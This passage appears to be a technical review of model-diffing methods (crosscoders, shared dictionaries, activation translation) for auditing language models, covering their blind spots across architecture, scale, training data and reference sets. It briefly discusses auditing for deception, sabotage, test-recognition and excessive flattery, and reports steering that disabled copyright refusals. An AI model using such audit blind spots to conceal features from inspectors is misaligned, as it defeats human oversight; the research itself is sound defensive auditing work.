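Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), explain a crosscoder's bias towards shared features by its limited number of entries. It has far fewer entries than the two models have features, so features that reduce the training loss more are more likely to get one. Suppose an entry for a feature exclusive to one model would reduce reconstruction error by 5 and add 3 to the sparsity penalty, for a net gain of 2. If both models had the feature, both amounts would double and the net gain would be 4. An exclusive feature therefore has to fire twice as often as an otherwise similar shared one to bring the same gain. Features for rare behaviours are already less likely to get an entry in any dictionary, and in a crosscoder their chances are even lower if the comparison model lacks them, which is when an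 auditor would most like to see them.

Training can also favor exclusive entries that each combine several concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, and found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated contexts. In synthetic data, the difference in frequency appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. Competition for entries is therefore a plausible cause of the difference, and it makes exclusive features harder to label as well as to find.

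These experiments compared closely related models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the bias towards shared features is stronger when the two models' activations differ substantially.

### False exclusive features

The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error, making a feature of both models look exclusive to one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen.

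In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes the weaker of a feature's two directions. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's, and λ is 0.5. The crosscoder chooses contributions u and v to minimize

```
(1 − u)² + (0.2 − v)² + 0.5 (u + v)
```

The best decoder length for the chat model, u, is 0.75. The best length for the base model, v, would be −0.05, but a length can't be negative, so v is 0. The relative decoder norm is therefore 1, which makes the feature look exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also has it, at a fifth of the strength.

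In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with a separate feature for each model. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss whenever it fires at strength 1. Two exclusive features, one for each model, add λ each, so the total is the same. The only disadvantage of the pair is that it uses one more feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which one feature was exclusive to the chat model, the other was exclusive to the base model, and their directions were identical.

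Their test, latent scaling, checks an apparently exclusive feature against the other model's real activations:

```
β_base = the multiple of f·d_chat that best fits the base activations
β_chat = the multiple of f·d_chat that best fits the chat activations
ν      = β_base / β_chat
```

In the shrinkage example, β_base is 0.2/0.75 and β_chat is 1/0.75, so their ratio ν is 0.2, which is the feature's true relative strength. To identify the cause, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the reconstruction of the base activations and on the reconstruction error. The feature's trace is in the error if the cause is shrinkage, and in the reconstruction if the cause is decoupling, because other features then represent the same information.

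They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the penalty above marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the test. With the same models, layer and text, most of the features that a BatchTopK crosscoder marked as exclusive passed. BatchTopK weakens both causes of the error because it doesn't penalize the length of a direction and because twins use up its limited number of active features. An auditor using the first crosscoder would have attributed to chat training many features that the base model already had.

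The choice also affected how well the relative norm identified features that matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the candidates with the most extreme relative norms closed 50% of the gap at the start of responses, while the other half closed 6%. With the older penalty, the relative norm did not separate useful candidates from useless ones, but latent scaling did.

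Even with the better crosscoder, the reconstruction error over full responses contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as all the features together.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with the bias towards shared features by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has one part for model A, one for model B and a shared part:

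```
x̂_A uses only the A part and the shared part
x̂_B uses only the B part and the shared part
```

A feature in the A part has a direction of length zero in B and gets no training signal from B's errors, so it can keep its entry by helping only with A.

A test with known answers used 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each of two synthetic models had about 51 concepts that the other lacked, and the second model's concepts were passed through a random linear map to imitate a different architecture. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It also beat a design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that sets aside some features as shared. In all three designs, exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, but reserving entries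 for them shortened the delay.

Some of the false alarms that came with this gain matched no concept, and an auditor could probably discard many of them because no description fits. Others were shared concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to one model. These are more troublesome because their labels make sense, and the only error is treating the concept as exclusive to that model.

Some false positives are expected because the auditor chooses how many entries to reserve for each model before knowing how many real differences there are. If the auditor reserves too many, training can still reduce the error by storing copies of shared concepts in each model's spare entries.

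Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, independently tested the design on Qwen2.5-3B and a version further trained to call external tools. Steering with one feature from the tuned model's reserved part raised correct tool use by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features for a similar effect (70 points). But steering with 38 features from the shared part also raised it by 62.5 points, so much of what distinguished the tuned model was still in the part that an auditor would skip. Shportko and colleagues describe the reserved part as a filter that concentrates the difference without containing all of it. Each test used only 40 prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

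A crosscoder can place many more features in one model's reserved part than in the other's. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) compares two image models, DINO and CLIP, using small groups of features called blocks. The crosscoder contained matches for 82% of the blocks in DINO's own dictionary, and 73% of those matches were in DINO's reserved part. It contained matches for only 53% of CLIP's blocks, mostly in the shared part. CLIP's features might largely be a subset of DINO's, or the crosscoder might have covered CLIP poorly. A short list of exclusive features is therefore weak evidence that a target is ordinary, unless the auditor also checks how much of the target the crosscoder covers.

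### The exclusivity score

There is no list of true differences between real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity by steering. They fitted a linear map with an offset between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder. For each feature of model A, they used this map to translate the feature's direction into model B, then steered A with the original direction and B with the translated one on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

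In crosscoders trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, exclusive features from the new design clustered at the maximum score of 5, while many of those from an ordinary crosscoder scored 1. Shared features from the two designs scored almost the same. Explained variance was 81.7% for both designs, so it again did not reflect the difference in exclusive features, and neither did the interpretability of the features.

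A high score means the translated direction failed to reproduce the effect. This may be because the second model lacks the feature or because the map translated it badly. In one example with the maximum score, steering made Llama describe floating islands and resorts, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". It's hard to believe that Qwen has no representation of floating islands. A random sample of features with the maximum score includes hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap-year calculations and the Django web framework for Qwen.

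Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" in a narrow sense: a feature is exclusive if one model has a direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in the other. The other model may still represent the concept across several features. So "exclusive to Qwen" in an audit report describes how Qwen represents something, and the auditor needs behavioural evidence before concluding that Llama lacks the corresponding ability or knowledge.

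### Two comparisons across model families

Jiralerspong and Bricken did find differences in behaviour between Llama and Qwen. Qwen's reserved part had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama's reserved part had a feature for American exceptionalism that made the model assert American superiority. Translating either feature into the other model and steering with it had almost no effect.

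The second comparison paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek's model also had a CCP alignment feature. GPT-OSS had a feature that made it identify as ChatGPT and another that controlled copyright refusals. Subtracting the copyright feature stopped the refusals, but the lyrics the model then supplied were mostly invented. Adding it made the model object on copyright grounds to a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

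The copyright feature is the best evidence that comparing models can reveal something nobody was looking for. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they did not know beforehand that the two models differed on copyright.

The list of findings also depended on the number of reserved features and on the random seed. The table covers the comparison of Llama and Qwen, and the percentages are the share of the dictionary reserved for each model:

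| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% | 3% | 5% (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Missed | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Missed | Missed | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's political status | Missed | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's relations with China | Missed | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 |
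| Falun Gong | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that larger reserved parts help find more specific differences. That seems likely, but they trained the smaller versions only once each. A 5% version missed the Taiwan feature in one of three runs, so a single miss at 3% could easily be bad luck. Even when a run misses a feature, another feature may cover the topic. In the run without a separate Taiwan feature, the broad CCP feature covered Taiwan's status along with Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests.

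The ordinary crosscoder's version of the CCP feature ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who read only the thousand most exclusive features would have missed it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most exclusive features did not mark a meaningful difference in behaviour. The next table shows how the number of features fell at each stage of their analysis. Each model had about 6,550 reserved features.

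| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude as worth a look | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as clear differences | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row may leave out real differences, because nobody examined thousands of features by hand. Claude received a list of worrying topics, including violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and security vulnerabilities, and flagged only features related to them, which is why most of the flagged features concern those topics. This step would have missed a real difference with an innocent-sounding description.

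Many of the flagged features had counterparts in the other model's reserved part. Qwen and Llama each had "exclusive" features for hacking, violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms, but they also count these pairs as possible false positives. The same pattern would appear if copies of shared concepts filled spare entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no such duplicates for the CCP or American exceptionalism features, which makes those findings more credible.

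### Distinctiveness is relative to the reference set

Even a perfect crosscoder would give different answers with different comparison models. Let the letters a to e stand for features, and suppose the target has {a, b, c, d}:

| Reference models | Rule | What looks distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | Flag what the reference lacks | d |
| {a, b, d} | Flag what the reference lacks | c |
| Both | Flag what neither has | Nothing |
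| Both | Flag what at least one lacks | c and d |

If auditors flag only features that no reference model has, adding references can only shorten the list, because each new model may add to what counts as normal. A larger and more varied reference set therefore hides more of the target's features. If auditors instead flag any feature that at least one reference lacks, adding references can only lengthen the list. This avoids hiding c and d, but real comparisons already produce thousands of exclusive features for each pair of models, so auditors could have an enormous number of extra features to review.

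Now suppose b is a flaw. The target and both references have it, so neither rule flags it. Adding more reference models would help only if the auditor used the second rule and at least one of the new models lacked b.

The CCP feature is probably a real example. It looked distinctive when Qwen was compared with Llama, and again when DeepSeek's model was compared with GPT-OSS. But DeepSeek built its model on a Qwen3 base. If Jiralerspong and Bricken had compared the two Chinese models with each other, the feature would probably have been among the shared ones, and an auditor looking only for differences would have missed it. They did not run that comparison, so this is an inference from the ones they did run.

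Software reviewers can usually skip unchanged lines because someone approved them earlier. Nobody has similarly reviewed all the features of Llama or Qwen, so a feature's presence in the reference model is no evidence that it is harmless.

The comparison can also show what the target lacks. Against a reference with features {a, b, c, e}, the target is missing e. If e is a mechanism for refusing dangerous requests, its absence could be the most important finding of the audit. But e would appear in the list of features exclusive to the reference, so an auditor who reads only the target's list would miss it.

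#### Differences of degree

Comparing sets of features shows whether a model has a feature, but not how much the model uses it. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, but their own results show why that might have been difficult. They took a steering direction for flattery from Llama, translated it through the crosscoder's shared features, and produced very similar flattery in Qwen. Both models evidently had the features needed for flattery. If an update only made a model use those features more often, a list of exclusive features might not change.

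Minder and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their crosscoder, which can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that now fires in different contexts. An auditor can look for differences of degree by comparing how strongly the shared features fire in each model, much as Anthropic did with two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result still depends on the comparison model. For example, a model that flatters users will look normal next to one that flatters them just as much.

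### Comparison as a first screen

In response to most of these problems, Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using comparison only to collect candidates, then checking those candidates with steering and behavioural tests. Anthropic similarly warned, when presenting the method, that it is "not a silver bullet" and that one comparison can surface thousands of unique features.

Steering deals well with false exclusive features, since an auditor can discard them after a few checks. It helps less with omissions, because it can only test features already on the list.

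Auditors can look for shared flaws with tests that need no comparison model, such as red-teaming, where people try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that gives dangerous instructions fails such a test even if every other model gives them too. But somebody has to think of the behaviour first, and nobody had thought to test whether GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model differed on copyright.

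## How the architecture, scale and training data of the reference models matter

A new model from another developer usually differs from the available reference models in architecture, size and training data. Most published experiments also vary these factors together. When features transfer poorly between two models, several differences could be the cause, and few studies include the control needed to separate their effects.

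### Architecture

Most of the experiments so far used dense Transformers, in which every token passes through all of a layer's weights. Many recent open models use a mixture of experts (MoE) instead. Some of their layers contain many sub-networks, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Recurrent models replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token. All these designs pass a vector from layer to layer, so researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on any of them. But the design may affect which concepts have their own direction and how often those directions are active.

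#### Mixture of experts against dense

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* describes a small but fairly well-controlled test. The researchers trained two five-layer models from scratch, one MoE and one dense, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models used the same number of weights per token. They then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer.

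An ordinary crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the standard objective overstates what two models share when their activations differ a lot. This may well be right, since competition for dictionary entries favours shared features in any crosscoder, but the low cosine similarity is poor evidence for it. Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so even a concept they represent in the same way would normally have unrelated directions. Steering both models with the feature and comparing the effects would be a better test.

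They then switched to a design that reserves some features as shared, gives each of these a single direction for both models, and penalizes them less than the others. Earlier comparisons of a model with its own fine-tuned version had set the penalty on shared features to 0.1–0.2 of the normal penalty. In this comparison, that ratio led to poor reconstruction of the activations, and a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. A single direction makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy because they start from the same weights. There is no such reason to expect one to fit two separately trained models, which may be why the lower ratio failed.

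The best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and sorted its features as follows:

| Assigned to | Features | Share | How often they fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE only | 910 | 4% | More often than shared features |
| Dense model only | 3,226 | 14% | Less often than shared features |
| Both | 18,940 | 82% | |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that an MoE reference would lack more of a dense target's features than a dense reference would lack of an MoE target's, and that the features missing from the MoE would tend to be rare. But the counts depend on cutoffs in relative decoder length (0.3 and 0.7), and the values did not form the three clear clusters usually seen when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. The MoE also had more total weights and an extra training term to spread tokens evenly over the experts. The experiment used one pair of models and did not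 label the features, so it is decent evidence that architecture affects the comparison even when the training text is identical, but weak evidence of how much.

#### Recurrent models against Transformers

Early evidence on recurrent designs was encouraging. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a Transformer and on Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token. Most of the features were similar in the two models, as were the circuits they used to continue a repeated pattern.

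Kotama and colleagues set a harder test, in which activations from one design had to replace those of the other. They took RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, and Tulu-Pythia-6.9B, a Transformer, and left the weights of both unchanged. A trained adapter encoded each model's activations into a shared space and decoded them again. The table gives the explained variance on new text:

| Activations to recover | Encoded from the same model | Encoded from the other model |
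|---|---|---|
| RWKV | 0.695 | 0.590 |
| Pythia | 0.711 | 0.559 |

Crossing from one model to the other lowered the score by 0.11–0.15, but the adapter lowered it by about 0.3 even without crossing. Someone who saw only the score of 0.559 might blame the architecture for a loss that comes mostly from the adapter.

Even the 0.11–0.15 may have little to do with architecture, because Kotama and colleagues did not run the same test on two Transformers. But they chose models that would be easy to connect. Both have 32 layers, 4,096-dimensional activations and the same tokenizer, and both were trained on The Pile, a large English corpus, so models with less in common could do much worse.

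RWKV's later layers could use activations translated from Pythia. When Pythia's first five layers fed into RWKV's last 27, the combined model answered 62.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for RWKV alone and 65.3% for Pythia. It did badly on Wikipedia text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 45.0, against 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. But the adapter that translated the activations had been trained only on instructions and responses. A linear map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced the perplexity to 21.7, so much of the apparent incompatibility came from the text used to fit the translation.

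Together with Qwen3.5, which attached well despite its linear attention, this suggests that recurrent layers alone are not a major obstacle. A model that was also trained on a different task may be harder to attach. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations translated from one model to another can be used to find the matching text. Three pairs of ordinary text generators scored well above chance, but Qwen2 paired with FLAN-T5, which reads its input with a separate encoder, scored at chance. This is only one pair, and the two models differ in many ways besides architecture.

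A shared architecture does not guarantee a match either. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B are dense Transformers like Llama, but both failed the compatibility screen for the Universal Activation Bus.

### Scale

Larger models usually have wider activations, more layers and more room for fine distinctions. To see how much of this a smaller model shares, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the early layers of one model, translated the activations with a linear map, and let a second model finish the computation. The models in each pair came from the same family. The table shows next-token loss, where lower is better:

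| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

None of the combined models did better than the small model alone. The last column matters most to an auditor with a small reference model, who has to translate a large target's activations into the small model's activation space. In the Gemma pair, this made the small model 0.21 worse, which is noticeable but far from a complete failure.

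#### What a small reference cannot detect

Chen and colleagues also transferred whole dictionaries. They translated the large model's activation h down, applied the small model's encoder E and decoder D, and translated the result back up. Leaving out the offsets:

```
scores           z = ReLU( E P_down h )
reconstruction   ĥ = P_up D z
```

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per activation and the 9B model has 3,584. P_down therefore discards at least 1,280 directions of the larger space. Suppose a feature t of the large model points along one of them:

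```
P_down t = 0    so    P_down (h + s t) = P_down h    for any strength s
```

The feature can fire at any strength without changing any score. A wider dictionary would not help, because all the translated features lie in the same 2,304 dimensions. In the previous examples, a dictionary with many features could combine them into almost any direction.

The discarded directions are a biased sample. Training fits P_down mainly to predict the small model's activations, so P_down is least likely to keep directions that don't help with that prediction. Concepts that only the large model represents are likely to lie in those directions. This is an inference from the training objective, and nobody has checked it by looking for a known feature in the discarded part.

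The transferred dictionaries left 21–42% of the 9B model's variance unexplained. Chen and colleagues suggest using a transferred dictionary as a starting point for training a new one. On the Pythia pair, this saved 30–50% of the computation at high levels of explained variance. SharedSAE avoids the limit on dimensions because it fits an encoder and decoder of the target's full width.

#### Which features transfer poorly

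Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of feature transfer well by having a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would, and semantic otherwise. On the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features transferred either very well or hardly at all.

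Chen and colleagues think a larger model may use most of its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. Their evidence is indirect, because the sorting is noisy and their measure of transfer is a correlation. If they are right, this is a problem for auditors, who care much more about features for deception or sabotage than features for commas.

A steering test showed the same uneven pattern. The researchers computed a direction for each of several European languages in one Gemma model and used it to steer the other model into answering in that language. For some languages this worked about as well as the second model's own direction, but for others it did not work at all, which an average over languages would have hidden. It tended to work better for more common languages.

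#### Tests on larger models

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested 34 pairs of models with up to 32 billion parameters. They translated one model's final activations and used the other model's output layer to turn them into words. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 70% by itself and 69% through the output layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Llama's score fell from 42% to 28% when its activations went through Qwen's output layer.

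This is reassuring for an auditor who uses a small reference model to read a large target, because the translation preserved the large model's answers. But a multiple-choice answer takes very little information to convey, so the translation could lose a fine distinction that the small model doesn't represent, and the score would not change.

Gorbett and Jana also tried activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and accuracy was zero each time. They conclude that the compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. Most borrowed tools read middle layers, but the zeros are weak evidence against using them there. The activations went straight to the output layer, which normally receives them only after all the other layers have processed them, so it would probably also perform poorly on the same model's own middle-layer activations. Chen and colleagues and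 Kotama and colleagues ran the remaining layers after translating, and their combined models worked.

Other studies include models above 15 billion parameters, but they measure how similar models are overall. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) covers models of up to 72 billion. There seems to be no published test of whether a dictionary from a small model misses a known feature of a model that large.

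### Training data

A model is unlikely to represent something that its training text never mentions. The political features that distinguished Qwen from Llama probably come from differences in training, since both are dense Transformers with about eight billion parameters.

#### Tokenizers, languages and domains

Developers usually build a tokenizer from a sample of text, so models with different training data often split words differently. Gorbett and Jana found that, across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of tokens on which the two tokenizers agreed. The tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in pairs that generated good text and at most 24% in pairs that generated bad text.

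This may help explain why Gemma and Apertus failed to match Llama in the compatibility screen. In Gorbett and Jana's test, Gemma did poorly with other model families and had a very different tokenizer from those models, but Apertus worked well with Mistral-Nemo. A model that looks incompatible with one reference may therefore suit another. The tokenizer probably matters less for a dictionary than it did in that test, because a dictionary doesn't have to produce tokens as the output layer does.

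The text used to fit a translation also matters, as the Wikipedia result for RWKV and Pythia suggests. Gorbett and Jana tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. A question-type classifier was 95–97% accurate on its own model's vectors. When they translated another model's vectors with a map fitted to unrelated text, accuracy was 58–66%. Adding 128 examples from the task raised it to 81–87%. An auditor could easily mistake such a loss for a missing feature.

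Nearly all of these tests used English text, so they can't show how well a reference model trained mostly on English would reveal, for example, what a Chinese model represents when it processes Chinese text.

#### Post-training and pruning

Post-training usually leaves a model more similar to its earlier version than to any other model, so it should be an easy test of whether a borrowed tool transfers. SharedSAE explained as much variance in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as a dedicated dictionary did. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes also transfer well. But a tool that transfers well on average can still miss something specific. The oracles in the guessing game missed secret words that a little fine-tuning had added to Qwen3.

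Pruning deletes some of a model's weights to reduce the computing resources it needs, which allows another comparison between a model and its earlier version. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, deleted between 20% and 60% of the weights in models with one or two billion parameters. They used magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also takes into account how active each weight's input is.

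Borobia and colleagues first applied published dictionaries, trained on the original models, to the pruned ones. For Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance left unexplained rose only from 1.1% to 2.4% after Wanda pruning removed half the weights. They conclude that the old dictionaries remain usable up to that level of pruning. But the same pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text usefully. The reconstruction score therefore gave almost no evidence about whether the features still had the same function in the model.

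The result for Gemma 2 2B is more reassuring. Pruning 30% of its weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 410 to 489 and unexplained variance from 26.7% to 28.3%.

Borobia and colleagues then trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and looked for features that matched those of the original. Rare features survived much better than common ones. In Gemma 3, after magnitude pruning deleted 30% of the weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. This appears at first to contradict the argument that a borrowed dictionary is most likely to miss rare features.

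Rare features probably seem to survive pruning because Borobia and colleagues used the same random seed for the original and pruned models. Both dictionaries presumably started from the same random directions, and a rare feature gets so few updates during training that it may stay near its starting point in both. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, yet dictionaries for the original and the lightly pruned model often shared more than half. Two different models should not produce more similar dictionaries than one model does. Comparing an original-model dictionary from one seed with a pruned-model dictionary from another would show whether rare features really survive.

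#### Does the target's own dictionary always suit it best?

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a case where a borrowed dictionary was more useful than the target's own. They looked for gaps in the training data for a detector of toxic requests, defining a gap as a relevant feature that fired on a broad collection of texts but never on the training set. They then had a language model write examples to fill the gaps and fine-tuned a model on those examples.

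One study tried Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B in every combination of three roles: the source of the features, the writer of the examples and the model being trained. Qwen2 became a better detector when the gaps were found with Llama's features rather than its own, whichever model wrote the examples. The gains were 1.60–5.13% on a measure that combines precision and recall, although Qwen2 had been the better detector before the extra training.

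The source model evidently made a difference, but the result doesn't mean that Llama's features describe Qwen2 better. The test measured how useful the new examples were, and a dictionary can yield useful examples without describing Qwen2 accurately. Llama's dictionary may also have been better trained or easier to label. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that a dedicated dictionary is accurate.

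### Common ancestry and the effective number of references

Ten reference models provide fewer than ten separate chances to include a feature of the target if some of them are related. Many of the 23 models that Hu and colleagues studied are related to others in the set. Mistral AI made its three Ministral 3 models by repeatedly pruning the larger Mistral Small 3.1 and training the pruned models to imitate it (distillation). Google distilled Gemma 2 2B and 9B from a larger model. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same text in the same order. Models from different developers can also be related, since RWKV and Pythia were both trained on The Pile.

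Distillation can spread unintended traits. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, describe earlier work in which a student model picked up a teacher's trait from number sequences and code that never mentioned it. This happened mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. If a flaw spreads through a model family this way, a reference set drawn from that family will make the flaw look normal.

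Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. They use a simple formula for how many independent answers the survey is worth, and it can serve as a rough guide here:

```
n_eff = n / ( 1 + (n − 1) ρ )
```

Here n is the number of references, and the correlation ρ measures, across many features, how well the presence of a feature in one reference predicts its presence in another. n_eff equals n when the references are independent (ρ = 0) and falls to 1 when they are copies of one another (ρ = 1). The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for independent values and σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n for correlated ones.

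Ten references with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 give an n_eff of 10/6.4, or about 1.6. A hundred equally correlated references would give only 1.66, because n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.67 here.

An auditor may care more about the chance that every reference lacks a feature. Suppose each reference has a 30% chance of having it. Ten independent references would all lack it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Now suppose that in 60% of cases all ten inherit the same answer from a common ancestor, and otherwise they are independent. The correlation is again 0.6, and the chance that all ten lack the feature is

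```
0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.028 = 0.43
```

Two independent references would both lack it 49% of the time, and three would all lack it 34% of the time. The ten relatives therefore provide only as much coverage as between two and three independent models. This is more than the 1.6 from the formula, which applies to averages rather than coverage.

When some references are more closely related than others, the formula becomes

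```
n_eff = n² / Σ ρ_ij
```

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each model with itself (ρ = 1). Take eight close relatives with a correlation of 0.9 and two models unrelated to anything else. The sum is 8 + 8 × 7 × 0.9 + 2 = 60.4, which makes n_eff about 1.7. Keeping only one of the eight relatives leaves three independent models and an n_eff of 3.

Removing seven models helps because the formula weights every model equally, so the eight relatives would otherwise dominate the average. The same could happen in SharedSAE, where each model counts equally in deciding which features are active, or in the Universal Activation Bus, which pulls a new model towards the average of the references. Extra relatives don't directly reduce coverage, though they may compete for dictionary entries.

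All the correlations in these examples are invented. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for a real reference set, and it would probably differ between kinds of feature. For example, almost any pair of models will have a feature for French, but a feature for recognising one company's safety tests might exist in only one model family.

### Do capable models converge anyway?

The choice of references would matter less if all capable models ended up with much the same features. Huh and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models approach a common representation of the world as they grow larger and learn from more data, even if one learns from text and another from images.

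#### Evidence for convergence

Hu and colleagues offer some of the best recent evidence for language models. They placed words in short prompts about, for example, feelings or typical situations, and recorded how each prompt shifted a word's activation in 23 base models from six families. They compared the models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations of the activation space. At the same relative depth, CKA for words and their contexts was above 0.7 for most of the pairs they show.

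Hu and colleagues also used similarities between word movements in Qwen2.5 7B to predict how unseen words would move in Llama, Ministral and Gemma. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities.

The match between a model's word movements and those of Qwen2.5 32B correlated more strongly with the model's ability than with its size. CKA, which measures that match, had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.31 with the number of parameters. If this holds generally, a recent small model could be a better reference for a capable target than an old large one. But five of the 16 models compared were smaller versions of Qwen2.5, so some of the match could come from belonging to the same model family. Hu and colleagues also point out that they can't separate ability from the quality of the training data.

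#### How much depends on the measure

Evidence for convergence tends to weaken when the test becomes more demanding. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the original comparison of text and image models. That test finds the k items closest to a given item in each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

```
score = (items on both lists) / k
```

With k = 10, the average score fell from 0.135 when there were 1,024 items to choose from to 0.008 when there were 15 million. Two models may pick the same nearest neighbour for a car in a small collection because it contains only one other car, but in a large collection the image model may pick a car in the same pose and the language model a description of the same make.

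Agreement between models of the same kind, such as two language models, stayed stable as the collection grew, so the result weakens the claim about text and images much more than it weakens the case for using one language model to read another. It is still a reason to be cautious about coarse tests. Two models could agree on a thousand everyday words but not on the difference between "my developers are testing me" and "exams", which an auditor may need to distinguish.

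Statistical corrections also affect how much models appear to converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that wide activations raise similarity scores by chance, and that picking the best match among many layers raises them further. Correcting for both removed most of the evidence for global convergence, but agreement about near neighbours remained. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting for the choice of best layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that vision and language models converged globally in how items relate to one another, but much less in exact distances.

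Comparing RWKV and Pythia can support an argument for or against convergence, depending on the measure. Before any translation, their CKA at matching layers averaged only 0.05, but a simple linear map from one model explained about half of the variance in the other.

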